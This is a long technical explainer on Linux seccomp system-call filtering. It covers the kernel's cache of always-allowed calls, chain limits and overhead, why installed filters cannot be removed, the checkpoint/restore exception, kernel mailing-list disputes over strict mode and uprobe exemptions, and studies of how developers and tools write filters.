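### The cache of always-allowed calls

A program's filters allow most of its system calls regardless of the arguments, so running the chain on every `read` and `write` produces the same answer each time. Since Linux 5.11, the kernel has worked out many of these answers in advance. YiFei Zhu and Cook wrote the feature, and Torvalds merged it in December 2020.

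Every filter record now includes a bitmap with one bit for each system call number. A bit is set to 1 when this filter and all older ones in its chain always allow the call. If the bit is 0, the kernel has to run the filters to determine the verdict. On x86-64, the record has a second bitmap for the older 32-bit convention.

The kernel fills in the bitmap when a process installs a filter:

1. If the thread already has a filter, the kernel copies that filter's bitmap. If not, it sets every bit to 1, because a thread without filters may make any call.
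2. For each bit that is still 1, the kernel steps through the new filter's instructions with that call number and the architecture filled in, and nothing else.
3. If it reaches an instruction that returns allow, it leaves the bit at 1.
4. If it reaches any other verdict, or an instruction that loads an argument or the instruction pointer, it changes the bit to 0. It does the same if it meets an instruction outside the handful that this simple procedure can follow.

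In the next example, filter A is the thread's first filter and the process then adds filter B:

| Call | Filter A | Bit in A's bitmap | Filter B | Bit in B's bitmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | Always allows | 1 | Always allows | 1 |
| `openat` | Always allows | 1 | Checks the flags | 0 |
| `socket` | Checks an argument | 0 | Always allows | 0 |
| `unshare` | Returns an error | 0 | Always allows | 0 |

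When filter B is installed on top of filter A, B's bitmap is the intersection of A's bitmap with the calls that B always allows. A new filter can remove calls from the permitted set but cannot add any, so a bit that is 0 in A's bitmap can stay 0 in B's without further work. When the thread makes a call, the kernel looks up one bit in the newest filter's bitmap. That bit covers every filter in the chain, so the lookup takes the same time for one filter as for thirty.

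If the bit is 0, the kernel runs every filter in the chain. For `openat` in the example, this includes A, even though A always allows the call. The kernel never caches log verdicts, because it has to write the log entry each time. Calls with the x32 bit set have numbers beyond the end of the bitmap, so they always go through the filters.

A debugging option lists the cache's contents for a process. Zhu's commit message in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/include/linux/seccomp.h, branch v6.6.143* shows part of the list for Docker's default filter on x86-64. System calls 0 to 3 (`read`, `write`, `open` and `close`) are labelled ALLOW, and call 135 (`personality`) is labelled FILTER because Docker's filter accepts only certain arguments for it. The option is off by default and requires administrator rights, since some users might not want a program to find out which calls it can definitely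 make.

According to a comment in the kernel source, the cache code also contains the only exception to filtering. On x86-64, the kernel inserts the calls `uprobe` and `uretprobe` into a program when an administrator traces its functions. A filter that refused them would break the traced program, and the filter's author could hardly have expected them. The cache always marks both as allowed, so no filter can block them.

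The order of instructions inside a filter affects how well the cache works. If a filter begins by loading an argument, the kernel gives up at the first instruction for every call number, and the bitmap is all zeros apart from the exception. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes a filter written with the cache in mind. gVisor is a sandbox that handles most of a program's system calls itself and uses a seccomp filter to restrict its own calls to the real kernel. The filter first checks for frequent calls whose arguments it has to inspect, then for rare calls whose arguments it has to inspect, and finally for calls that it always allows. The always-allowed calls can come last because the kernel normally uses the bitmap to allow them without running the filter.

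Within each of the two later groups, gVisor's filter uses a binary search, which halves the list of candidates with each comparison. Finding one number among 300 takes about nine comparisons, while checking them one by one can take up to 300. Perot notes that Chromium and libseccomp, a widely used library for generating filters, also use binary searches.

### How long a chain can be

Each filter can have at most 4,096 instructions, and the kernel limits the whole chain to 256 KB, or 32,768 instructions at 8 bytes each. The kernel adds 4 to the instruction count for each filter already in the chain. If a new filter would take the total over the limit, the installation fails with ENOMEM and the existing chain is unchanged.

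If all the filters have the same length *L*, then *k* of them fit as long as *kL* + 4(*k* − 1) is no more than 32,768:

| Instructions per filter | Filters that fit |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 7 |
| 100 | 315 |
| 7 (the `socket` filter shown earlier) | 2,979 |

Eight filters of the maximum length would just fit without the penalty, which limits the eighth to 4,068 instructions. These figures are upper limits because the kernel counts instructions after translating each filter into a newer form of BPF, which is usually longer.

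The limit applies separately to each path through the filter tree. A build tool can start any number of compilers that each add a filter, because each compiler's filter is on a different branch. The limit becomes a problem only when each new process adds a filter and then starts the next, which lengthens the chain with every generation. Inherited filters also count towards the limit, so a program may be unable to add its own filters if its ancestors added too many.

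A process can have many filters attached. In May 2020, Kees Cook reported in *new seccomp mode aims to improve performance* that systemd-resolved, a background service that looks up internet names, had 32. He suspected that systemd was building filters very inefficiently, perhaps one for each system call. The `Seccomp_filters` line in `/proc/<pid>/status` shows how many filters a running process has.

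### What filtering costs

In *selftests/seccomp* (2020), Cook measured how much time a chain of filters adds to `getpid`, a system call that does almost nothing except return the process's ID. The test ran on an x86 machine with the new cache and with BPF compiled to machine code. Each of the four filters had only two instructions. The cache could cover three of them, which loaded the call number and returned allow, but not the fourth, which loaded an argument before returning allow.

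| Filters installed | Time per call | Added by seccomp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 ns | |
| One cacheable | 675 ns | 29 ns |
| Two cacheable | 675 ns | 29 ns |
| Two cacheable, then one that loads an argument | 732 ns | 86 ns |
| The same three, then another cacheable one | 752 ns | 106 ns |

Entering the seccomp code and looking up the bit takes the first 29 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A second cacheable filter adds no measurable time. The filter that loads an argument adds 57 ns, because the kernel must then run all three filters, at about 19 ns each. The fourth filter is cacheable on its own, but it inherits a bitmap in which the bit for `getpid` is already 0, so the kernel has to run it too.

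At 20 ns per filter, a chain of 32 would add about 670 ns to each call that the cache doesn't cover, roughly doubling the time for `getpid` on Cook's machine. Longer filters would take longer to run.

Rossi and colleagues measured `getpid` on a more recent kernel, Linux 6.8.0, on a server with a Threadripper 2950X processor. A call took an average of 166 ns without seccomp and 217 ns with it. The added 51 ns is of the same order as Cook's figures but is a larger share of the total because the call without seccomp is much faster on this machine.

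Few programs spend most of their time on system calls as quick as `getpid`. Rossi and colleagues also tested nine server programs and compared their response times at the 90th percentile, the time within which a server answers 90% of requests. With seccomp, this time rose by 0.1% for the web server Nginx (from 7.407 to 7.414 ms), by 5.6% for the database MySQL and by 9.9% for the web server Lighttpd (from 11.442 to 12.578 ms). Filtering can hardly explain the Lighttpd result directly, because at 51 ns per call, it would take more than 20,000 system calls per request to add 1.1 ms. More likely, small delays add up when many requests are waiting in a queue, or the measurement varied from run to run.

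To estimate how much filtering slows gVisor, Perot replaced its filter with one that allows everything and timed the build of a large software library. The build finished up to 3.4 seconds sooner, which is about 3.6% of the total time and about 15% of the time that gVisor adds. gVisor is an unfavourable case because its filter checks many arguments, and one system call by the sandboxed program can lead to several by gVisor, each of which the kernel has to filter.

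## Why an installed filter cannot be removed

The kernel has no operation that takes a filter off a running thread. According to the Linux kernel source, `seccomp()` offers four operations, and any other request fails with EINVAL, the error for an invalid argument:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set strict mode | Puts the calling thread in strict mode |
| Set filter mode | Adds a filter to the calling thread and, with TSYNC, to the other threads of its process |
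| Get action availability | Reports whether the kernel supports a particular verdict |
| Get notification sizes | Reports the sizes of the records that the kernel and a supervisor exchange |

The first two operations add restrictions, and the other two only report information. The older `prctl` interface can set only those same two modes.

A program also cannot edit an installed filter. The kernel runs its own copy of the instructions, so changing the original in the program's memory has no effect. The kernel lets a tracer read filters, but not change or delete them. A supervisor can use its filter's listener only to handle held calls. Closing the listener leaves the filter in place. Calls waiting for an answer fail with ENOSYS, as do any later calls that would have gone to the listener.

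Root has no special right of removal, because no capability lets a thread take a filter off.

A filter can block the installation of further filters by refusing `seccomp()` and the equivalent `prctl` operation. The chain is then fixed for that process and all its descendants. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a process can add filters only if those already attached allow the call.

An administrator can change one seccomp setting that affects running processes, the list of verdicts that the kernel logs. Removing "errno" from the list, for example, stops the kernel from logging refused calls, but it still refuses them.

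### When a thread's chain changes

The kernel changes the pointer to a thread's newest filter on four occasions:

| Event | Where the pointer leads afterwards | Effect on restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| The thread installs a filter | To the new filter, which links to the old chain | They stay the same or increase |
| Another thread uses TSYNC | To that thread's new filter | They stay the same or increase, because the old chain is part of the new one |
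| The thread is created by a fork | To its creator's newest filter | They match the creator's |
| The thread exits | Nowhere | The thread makes no more system calls |

The earlier proof showed that adding a filter, the first event in the table, can only shrink the permitted set. The table shows that no other event in a thread's life can enlarge that set. A thread starts with its creator's restrictions and keeps them all until it exits, and so do its children and their children. To run a compiler without filter B, a developer has to start it from a process that never had B.

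The function that clears the pointer, `seccomp_filter_release`, first checks that the thread is exiting. If it isn't, the kernel prints a warning and leaves the filter chain unchanged. A running thread would therefore keep its filters even if a kernel bug called this function too early.

### Modes only change once

Each thread also has a mode: 0 for no seccomp, 1 for strict mode and 2 for filter mode. A comment in the source gives the rule: "Once current->seccomp.mode is non-zero, it may not be changed." The result of a request depends on the thread's current mode:

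| Current mode | Request for strict mode | Request to add a filter | Request for mode 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enters strict mode | Enters filter mode | Error |
| Strict | Kernel kills the thread | Kernel kills the thread | Kernel kills the thread |
| Filter | Error | Adds the filter, if the existing ones allow the call | Error |

In strict mode, any request made through `seccomp()` or `prctl()` is fatal because neither is among the four permitted calls. In filter mode, a request for strict mode fails, even though strict mode is more restrictive than almost any filter. The 2026 dispute described below was about this restriction.

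### The dead mode

The kernel has a fourth seccomp mode, which no program can request. Kees Cook added it in February 2022 for threads that seccomp has already tried to kill. He wrote in the commit message that after such an attempt, seccomp "should never see that process again".

The mode is useful because killing a process takes more than one step. When a filter returns the verdict to kill the process, the following happens:

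1. The kernel sets the calling thread's mode to 3, the dead mode.
2. It writes a log entry, if logging is enabled for this verdict.
3. It sends the process a fatal signal, SIGSYS, and skips the system call.
4. The thread handles the signal before it returns to its own code, and the process ends.

Step 4 relies on the kernel's signal code, which is separate from seccomp. If a bug there let the thread survive, it would go back to running the program that had just attempted a forbidden call. The kernel would then probably allow the thread's next `read` or `write` if there were no dead mode. The dead mode makes the kernel reject that call without running the filters, print a warning and end the thread directly instead of sending another signal.

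The kernel also sets the dead mode for strict mode violations and for the verdict that kills a single thread. The ordinary rule against changing modes makes the dead mode permanent, since its value, 3, differs from any mode a program can request.

### Why the program must not be able to undo its own filter

Suppose a malicious source file exploits a bug in the compiler and gives an attacker control of it. The kernel cannot detect the change, because the same thread is still making system calls under the same user account. If `seccomp()` could remove filters, the attacker could call it as easily as the compiler could, and the filter would restrict only programs that no attacker controlled.

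A program has to give up the ability to remove a seccomp filter when installing it, while the program is still trustworthy. Otherwise, an attacker who later took over the program could remove the filter. Requiring a password for removal would not prevent this, because the program would have to keep the password in its memory, where the attacker could read it. Allowing only root to remove filters would also leave a gap, because many system services run as root, and an attacker who took over one of them could remove its filter.

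An alternative would be to let a trusted party outside the program lift the restriction. For example, if the compiler needed a network connection to check a licence, the build tool could briefly allow it. But the compiler's confinement would then depend on the build tool as well as the kernel, and an attacker could try to take over the build tool or trick it into lifting the filter. The kernel would also need rules for who may lift which filter, and for calls already in progress when the filters change. Seccomp avoids these problems, and anyone who reads a process's filters knows the upper limit of what it can do for as long as it runs. The drawback is that a filter that turns out to be too strict cannot be loosened before the process exits.

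Two patches proposed in February 2018 would have allowed more flexible filters by letting seccomp use eBPF, the newer and richer form of BPF, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. eBPF programs can use maps, data tables that other processes can also write to, so a filter that consulted a map could change its decisions after installation. One of the patches left maps out, and the slides quote a common opinion that eBPF support "only makes the code more complex". In the kernel source as of April 2026, seccomp still accepted only the older form of BPF from programs that install filters.

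### The exception for checkpoint and restore

A privileged tracer can temporarily switch off seccomp for another process. The feature exists for CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a tool that saves the complete state of a running process to disk and recreates it later, possibly on another machine. Tycho Andersen explained in *[PATCH] seccomp* (2015) that filters interfered with both saving and restoring.

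To save a process, CRIU inserts code into it to collect information that only the process itself can obtain. This code makes system calls, and if the process's filters forbid them, the kernel may kill the process that CRIU is trying to save. Restoring has a different problem. CRIU loads its own code into the new process, rebuilds the saved state, including the filters, and finally has to remove its code from the process's memory. The filters it has just restored may forbid this last step. With suspension, the restore works as follows:

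1. CRIU attaches to the new process as a tracer and suspends seccomp.
2. Its code in the process restores the saved state and installs the filters, which have no effect yet.
3. The code removes itself from memory.
4. CRIU detaches, and the filters take effect before the program continues.

Suspension leaves the filter chain and the mode unchanged. The kernel tests for suspension at the start of the seccomp check and, if it is active, skips the rest of the check. According to the Linux man-pages, suspension works in any mode, including before the process has installed its first filter.

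The option is called `PTRACE_O_SUSPEND_SECCOMP`. It has been available since Linux 4.3, according to a Linux man-pages correction, and the kernel sets several conditions for its use:

- The kernel must include support for checkpoint and restore, which is a build option.
- The tracer must have CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace, the one the system starts with. An administrator whose powers are confined to a container's user namespace can install filters but cannot suspend seccomp.
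- The tracer must not be under seccomp itself. If an attacker takes over a filtered service that runs as root, the service still cannot switch off another process's filters.
- The tracer's own seccomp protection must not be suspended.

Andersen's first draft, of 1 June 2015, had fewer safeguards. It used a single command to suspend and resume seccomp, and recorded the suspension in the target process. If the tracer had crashed before resuming seccomp, the target would have stayed unfiltered. Andy Lutomirski objected that CRIU had to freeze the target reliably first "to avoid massive security holes", and asked what would happen if the target was running. Andersen replied that the tracing system requires the target to be stopped, but was not sure that this was enough. Lutomirski also disliked adding a test to every filtered system call for a rarely used feature.

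In the second version, Andersen made suspension an option tied to the tracer's attachment and added the rule that the tracer must have no filters. The third version, four days after the first, kept this option. Suspension ends as soon as the tracer detaches or dies, and a tracer that attaches later has to request it again. Andersen noted that tracers could already get around seccomp at the time, but developers were discussing how to close this gap, and he wanted suspension to be safe once they had.

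Even this narrow exception was missing a permission check, which Linus Torvalds merged in March 2022, according to the Linux kernel's commit history. A kernel test by Jann Horn and Cook now tries to set the option without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, while attaching and afterwards, and checks that the kernel refuses. A general operation for lifting filters would need similar safeguards, and there would be more ways to get them wrong.

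### The 2026 dispute over strict mode

The kernel does not let a filtered thread enter strict mode, because the thread already has a different seccomp mode. It refuses even though the switch, like adding another filter, could only take away calls that the existing filters permit.

Jamie Hill-Daniel (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] seccomp*, proposed letting a process enter strict mode when it already has a filter. Docker installs a filter on its containers by default, so a program that requires strict mode cannot enable it there. To run the program, the user has to switch off Docker's filter, which weakens the container's protection. Hill-Daniel's patch added an internal combined mode, in which the kernel would apply the strict mode check and then run the filters. He first posted it in March and sent it again on 26 May.

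Will Drewry, who wrote filter mode, replied on LKML on 12 June. He had kept the modes apart partly to minimise the number of checks on each system call, and because a filter can do the work of strict mode. He had expected anyone who needed both to install a filter of about 80 bytes. On x86-64, such a filter could look like this:

```
0  load the architecture
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 7
2  load the system call number
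3  if it is 0 (read), go to 8
4  if it is 1 (write), go to 8
5  if it is 15 (return from a signal handler), go to 8
6  if it is 60 (exit), go to 8
7  return KILL THREAD
8  return ALLOW
```

At 8 bytes per instruction, the filter takes up 72 bytes. A process in a Docker container can install it on top of Docker's filter without changing the kernel.

Drewry saw two problems with combining the modes. Filters would apply to a program in strict mode, so a filter could return an error for a `write` that strict mode always permits. Developers would also have to review every place in the kernel that refers to filter mode. For example, the function that lets a tracer read a process's filters returns an error unless the mode is exactly 2, so it would not have worked in combined mode. Drewry also asked whether the patch could accidentally overwrite the dead mode, since it removed the rule that prevents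 this.

The first version would have let a thread weaken its restrictions. Its new test covered strict mode and filter mode but not the combined mode. If a thread in combined mode had asked for either of the others, the kernel would have given it that mode alone. Strict mode would normally kill a thread for making the request, but not while a tracer had suspended seccomp. The existing rule prevents such cases with a single comparison.

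On LKML, Lutomirski suggested that when a filtered program asks for strict mode, the kernel could install an equivalent filter for it. Hill-Daniel had already tried this and found it surprisingly complex. He explained there that the filter's contents depend on how the kernel was built, such as whether it supports the 32-bit convention, and that each extra instruction changes how far other instructions have to jump. To Lutomirski, the more basic problem was that no filter verdict has quite the same effect as a violation of strict mode. Strict mode ends the thread with SIGKILL, while the kill verdicts use SIGSYS, so a parent process that checks how its child died could notice the difference. He thought an exact equivalent would need its own variant of the kill verdict.

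Cook objected to the whole idea on LKML on 13 June. He called strict mode "kinda deprecated" and wrote that nothing new should use it. The bug report Hill-Daniel had linked to contained only a demonstration program, so Cook asked which applications needed strict mode and why their developers could not switch to filters. He wanted to add complexity to seccomp only if it was absolutely necessary.

Two days later, Hill-Daniel (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, proposed a simpler design. A filtered thread that asked for strict mode would stay in filter mode and get an extra flag, and the kernel would run the filters before the strict check. Hill-Daniel also moved the dead marker out of the mode field, so that a mode change could not overwrite it. Because the filters would run first, if one returned notify for a call that strict mode forbids, a supervisor could have carried out the call for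 the thread before the kernel killed the thread for making it.

In response to Cook's question about applications, Hill-Daniel wrote on LKML that he had originally been trying to run an old program in a container but no longer had the details. Cook replied the same day that he would prefer to have the old program adjusted, and that there was no reason to make seccomp more complex for something that was no longer a problem. For programs without available source code, he linked to a small wrapper program he had written.

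Hill-Daniel was right that the kernel was refusing a safe request, and a user who turns off Docker's filter to get around this ends up less protected. But nobody in the discussion named a program still in use that needed the change, and a short filter provides almost the same restriction. The kernel can combine any number of filters because they all return values on the same scale. Strict mode is a separate check that kills threads in its own way and returns no such value, so the kernel accepts further restriction only as more filters.

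## What permanent restrictions cost

The writer of a filter must decide in advance what a program may need until it exits. If the filter is too strict, the program fails and must restart under a different one, so it is easier to allow too much. Rossi and colleagues report that most production software installs a permissive filter at start-up and rarely adds a stricter one later.

### Starting a program under a filter

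When the build tool's child installs filter C before calling exec, the filter has to allow exec and the calls that prepare the compiler to run. For most programs, a loader first opens the shared library files and maps them into memory, and the C library then sets itself up. The compiler's own code may never need some of these calls, but filter C will allow them until the process exits.

These preparations make filters longer. Rossi and colleagues recorded the system calls of nine server programs with the standard tool strace and with their own tool, SysComb. SysComb, which starts recording only after the preparations are over, produced shorter lists than strace, which starts before exec.

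The shorter lists require installing the filter from inside the new program. Minijail, Google's sandboxing tool for ChromeOS and Android, does this with a small library that the loader brings in along with the program's other libraries. All nine servers passed their test suites in Minijail under the shorter lists. The method relies on the program loading Minijail's library, so it is better suited to programs that are trustworthy when they start than to ones that may already be malicious.

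The filter also applies to every program started later. Suppose the build tool runs a downloader, which needs `socket`, and a debugger, which needs `ptrace`, the system call for controlling another process. A filter on the build tool has to allow every call that any of its descendants needs, because none of them can regain a call that an inherited filter blocks. The compiler can then use `socket` and `ptrace` too, unless somebody writes another filter to block them.

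SysXCHG, a research system from 2023, let the kernel change a process's filters at every exec, so that each program ran under its own filters. According to Rossi and colleagues, SysXCHG required extensive changes to how the kernel passes filters on. Changing filters at exec also removes the guarantee that a program can never gain access to more system calls by starting another program.

### Narrowing in stages

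A program that cannot start under a strict filter can add one later. A web server needs many calls while it reads its settings and opens its network port, and fewer once it only answers requests:

1. The server installs a filter that allows the calls for both phases, and `seccomp()` itself.
2. It reads its settings and opens the port.
3. It installs a second filter, which refuses the calls it needed only for setting up. If there will be no third filter, this one can refuse `seccomp()` as well.
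4. It begins to accept requests from strangers.

Each stage's filter has to allow everything the server needs in that stage and in all later ones. If the server can return to an earlier stage, all stages in the loop need the same filter.

Researchers have worked on this idea since at least 2017, mostly with two stages. One early system, TSP (2020), needed the server's source code and a modified compiler. In their August 2026 paper, Rossi and colleagues marked three points in the code of each of the nine servers to separate four stages: starting up, waiting for connections, serving a request and closing down. SysComb recorded the calls that each server made in each stage while it ran its test suite, then added to each stage the calls that later stages needed. For example, the policy for Nginx stops allowing `listen`, the call that makes a port ready for connections, when the server enters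 its main loop.

SysComb also produced a second set of filters that could widen again from one stage to the next, which seccomp does not permit. The table shows how many fewer calls each set allowed, on average, than a single filter for the server's whole life:

| Stage | Filters that only narrow | Filters that can widen again |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0% | 35.2% |
| Waiting for connections | 11.8% | 48.0% |
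| Serving a request | 20.8% | 22.1% |
| Closing down | 76.3% | 76.3% |

The difference between the columns is the effect of making filters permanent. It is large at the start, because the first filter has to allow everything the server needs later. It falls to little more than one percentage point when the server is handling data from strangers and is most exposed to attack.

### New system calls and the wrong error

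A filter that works for a program today may break it after an update. In 2021, programs in many Docker containers could no longer create threads after version 2.34 of the GNU C library began using `clone3`, a newer system call for creating processes and threads, in place of `clone`. The library falls back to `clone` only if `clone3` fails with ENOSYS ("not implemented"), the error returned by kernels without `clone3`. Docker's default filter had no rule for `clone3`, so the call failed with EPERM ("not permitted") and the library didn't try `clone`. A bug report, *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*, describes how this stopped chronyd, a service that keeps a computer's clock accurate.

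The developers of runc, the program that sets up containers for Docker, had tried to prevent this kind of failure. A filter doesn't record whether a missing call was left out on purpose or was unknown to whoever wrote the filter, so runc guesses from the call's number, since Linux numbers new calls roughly in sequence. If the number is higher than any in the filter, runc treats the call as newer than the filter and has the kernel return ENOSYS. Other missing calls get EPERM. `clone3` is number 435, but Docker's list already included calls with higher numbers, so runc wrongly treated `clone3` as a deliberate omission and had the kernel return EPERM.

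Docker could not allow `clone3` without losing a check that its filter makes on the flags of `clone`, partly to stop programs from creating new namespaces. `clone` takes these flags in a register, but `clone3` takes a pointer to memory that contains them, and a filter cannot read that memory. Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, therefore made Docker's filter return ENOSYS for `clone3`. The library then falls back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can check. This rule needed a correction because ENOSYS is error 38 on most architectures but 89 on MIPS, so a filter saved as a file for one would have returned the wrong error on the other.

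Developers disagreed about whether the fix belonged in containers. In *[PATCH] fix create thread failed in unprivileged process [BZ #28287]*, a discussion on the C library's development, one developer called EPERM a bug in the container. The contributor who had proposed a workaround replied that older versions of Docker would stay broken. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, wrote in July 2021 that the correct fix was to add `clone3` to the filter and either allow it or return ENOSYS. He added that the choice of error was a general problem, not specific to one library.

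Returning ENOSYS works because most software still has code for older kernels, but programs under the filter then behave as if the kernel were old. Sarai (2024), in the conference talk *seccomp filtering for struct pointers*, gave the example of `openat2`, a newer call for opening files that can confine file lookups to one directory. Many filters refuse `openat2` because it takes its options through a pointer, so system programs such as systemd have trouble using this protection.

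A supervisor cannot easily check `clone3`'s options. geofft (2025) asked about this in *clone3() + seccomp = bad*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, and a reader called alip replied that another thread could change the options after the check. A sandbox therefore has to refuse `clone3` or carry out the whole operation itself. alip described refusing it with ENOSYS as common practice.

### The call that the kernel exempted

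Returning ENOSYS helps only if the calling code has a fallback. A January 2025 report to the Linux kernel mailing list concerned the `uretprobe` system call, which had none. When an administrator traces a program, the kernel inserts this call into it to report when a function returns. Until 2024 the inserted instructions triggered a breakpoint, the mechanism debuggers use to stop a program, but Linux 6.11 replaced the breakpoint on x86-64 with the faster system call.

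The inserted instructions run inside the traced program, so its filters apply to them. Docker's filter had no rule for `uretprobe` and blocked it, and the program crashed because the inserted code could not handle the failed call. Eyal Birger, who reported the problem, reproduced it without Docker, using a small program whose filter allowed only `write` and `exit_group`. Jiri Olsa, a kernel developer, first considered having the inserted code fall back to the breakpoint if the call failed.

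Birger instead proposed that seccomp let `uretprobe` through whatever the filters returned. Cook objected that similar calls, such as the one for returning from a signal handler, already needed explicit permission, and that Docker could correct its filter by editing a text file. Birger (2025) answered that the tracer, the traced program and Docker had worked together until somebody upgraded the kernel. The traced program did not contain the call, because another process had caused the kernel to insert it. That made Cook more opposed, since a process might well want to block a call inserted this way. He wrote on LKML on 18 January, "I do not want to have policy within seccomp itself".

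On 6 February Cook accepted the exemption after all, according to LKML. In the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v6.14-rc2'*, he called it "really a work-around" that might change in the future. The US government's vulnerability database lists the original fault (NVD, *CVE-2025-21834 Detail*). In August, Olsa's *seccomp: passthrough uprobe systemcall without filtering* (2025) added a second exempt call, `uprobe`, which replaces the breakpoint at other traced points in a program. The comment above the code still read "Our single exception to filtering", so it was out of date. Both calls are also exempt in strict mode.

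The dispute was partly about who should keep a filter up to date. In *Protocol ossification*, another LWN discussion, mb (2025) argued that developers expect to revise a filter when they update a program, but not when somebody updates the kernel. Another reader, cesarb, pointed out that a browser's developers write its filter and release the two together, while Docker's developers write one for programs they have never seen. A third, fw, thought that containers nevertheless worked more reliably than browser sandboxes, because ENOSYS lets programs fall back on code they already have for older kernels.

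Because of the exemption, no filter can now protect a program from a bug in these two calls. In *Hard disagree* (2025), also on LWN, a reader called ibukanov wanted to be able to block `uretprobe` until developers had tested it thoroughly. The reader intelfx replied that the kernel already rejects the call if it comes from anywhere but the inserted code, and that any feature may have bugs. The worry was reasonable, since in March 2025 the kernel's developers merged Olsa's *uprobes/x86: Harden uretprobe syscall trampoline check*, which tightened that test after a report that a program that wasn't being traced this way might be able to pass it.

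### Brokers and less restricted launchers

Sometimes a program needs a forbidden operation for a good reason. The compiler may have to contact a licence server, for instance, although its filter refuses `socket`. A less restricted process, known as a broker, can do this for it without any change to the compiler's filters. If the build tool acts as the broker, it works like this:

1. The build tool creates a local connection to its child before the child becomes the compiler.
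2. The compiler sends a message over this connection, asking for access to the licence server.
3. The build tool compares the request with its own rules and opens the network connection.
4. It sends the new connection's file descriptor back to the compiler.
5. The compiler uses the descriptor with ordinary `read` and `write` calls, which its filter allows.

The build tool makes the `socket` call, so only the build tool's filters apply to it. A broker can also make finer distinctions than a filter. If the compiler requests a file by name, the broker receives its own copy of the name, which the compiler's threads cannot change between the check and the use. The compiler cannot start its own broker, because any child would inherit the same restrictions.

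A broker can help only with operations that one process can perform for another. It can open a file and hand over the descriptor, but alip notes that Linux offers no reliable way to change another process's current directory or replace the program it is running. For these cases, alip suggests new system calls that would let the caller choose which process to act on.

Starting programs raises a similar problem. If the compiler starts a linker, which joins compiled files into a finished program, the linker inherits the compiler's chain C, B, A. If the linker needs a call that C refuses, the compiler can ask the build tool to start the linker. The build tool forks, and the child installs a filter written for the linker, L, and calls exec. The linker's chain is then L, B, A. Each program can have a filter that fits it as long as a less restricted ancestor starts it.

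With either arrangement, the compiler's filter no longer fully limits what an attacker inside the compiler can do, because the attacker can also send requests to the build tool. Safety then depends on how well the build tool checks those requests. If it allows any path that begins with the project's directory, the attacker can request one that starts there and then leads back out to the developer's private keys. If it starts any program with any options, the attacker can have it start a shell under the build tool's own, looser filters. The build tool should therefore offer only a short list of operations and choose the programs and most of their options itself. It also has to read messages from a process that may be hostile, and a bug in the code that reads them could give the attacker control of the build tool.

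Rossi and colleagues reject designs that leave decisions to another process because that process gives attackers another target and because passing calls to it is slow. In their `getpid` test, a call took 5,167 ns when seccomp passed it to another process, about 24 times as long as under an ordinary filter. The delay matters little for a single licence check, but it would slow down a program that had to pass a call to another process for every file.

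### How well developers write filters

Brokers and staged filters both require someone to know which system calls a program needs. For *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), Alhindi and Hallett watched seven developers try to find out. All seven had used seccomp before, and each received about $250 for a 90-minute session. They had one hour to restrict a 115-line C program that checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result, and renames the log file when it grows too large. They could change the program and use any documentation or tools.

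Alhindi and Hallett had expected similar answers, since the program was short and held no surprises. The filters turned out to be completely different:

| Developer | Calls in the filter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | Worked, but lacked the call for exiting after an error |
| P2 | 11 | Worked, and also checked some arguments |
| P3 | 22 | Worked, and included variants for other architectures |
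| P4 | 1 | Did not work |
| P5 | 26 | Worked, but lacked the exit call and allowed unneeded calls |
| P6 | 11 | Worked |
| P7 | 27 | Worked, but allowed unneeded calls |

All six working filters listed the permitted calls and refused the rest. P5 and P7 copied their lists from strace output, which included the calls that only prepare a program to run. Their filters allowed 15 calls that the program did not need, including the one for starting other programs, so an attacker who took over the program could have started new processes.

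Some mistakes appeared only after the program had run for a while. P5 gave strace's output to ChatGPT and asked it for a filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which P5 noticed and corrected. The next version stopped the program after a few rounds, when the log file reached its size limit and the program tried to rename it. strace had not run long enough to record that call. P5 took the longest of the six who succeeded. P7's filter once killed the program for a call that the kernel uses to resume an interrupted sleep, and P7 could not reproduce the failure. In real use, such a filter might pass every test and fail weeks later.

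Nobody rearranged the program to open its files and connections before installing the filter, although doing so would have allowed a stricter filter. P2 did not want to change a whole program just to suit seccomp. Only P2 checked system call arguments, and several others feared that such checks would break when the program changed.

Seven people are too few to show how common these mistakes are, and Alhindi and Hallett do not claim that their results apply to developers in general. The participants also worked under observation and time pressure. But they were more experienced than most programmers, and the program was far simpler than a compiler or a web server.

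SysComb automates the work that these developers did by hand. It uses eBPF to record the system calls in each stage and later to block all others, without changes to the application or the kernel. To measure the added protection, Rossi and colleagues examined 45 kernel vulnerabilities that attackers exploit through particular system calls. For 17 of them, the filter for the serving stage protected more of the nine servers than a single filter for the whole run did. One vulnerability depended on `write`, which every server needs, so neither kind of filter could block it.

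The tests also covered 17 system calls that are common in shellcode, the short pieces of machine code that attackers inject into a program. With each call counted once per server, a single filter blocked 55.9% of them and the serving-stage filter blocked 72.8%. Out of 535 shellcode samples, the serving-stage filter stopped an average of 98 more per server than the single filter did.

Rossi and colleagues describe SysComb's speed as comparable to seccomp's. That is true of seven of the servers, where 90th-percentile response times were at most about 4% longer under SysComb. The increase was 8% to 10% for Apache and 10% to 13% for Nginx, depending on how SysComb blocked the calls.

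The method has other limits. The test suites covered an average of 79.3% of the servers' code, so a recorded list can miss a rare call, as P5's did. SysComb records system call numbers but not arguments, and it does not directly support programs in languages such as Python and Java. Loading it requires administrator rights, whereas any program can install a seccomp filter on itself. An attacker with enough privileges could also alter or remove SysComb's filters, so it needs another mechanism, such as a Linux Security Module, to protect them.

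Filters that can widen again also guarantee less protection than their short lists of allowed calls suggest. SysComb lets a server move between stages only in the order it recorded, so an attacker cannot jump to an arbitrary stage. But an attacker who controls the server's code may be able to trigger the permitted moves one after another and use the calls of every stage that can still follow. Together, these are exactly the calls a narrowing-only filter would have allowed from the start. The short lists do stop injected code that needs a forbidden call immediately and is not written to reach the stage that permits it.

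## How a supervisor decides system calls through user notification

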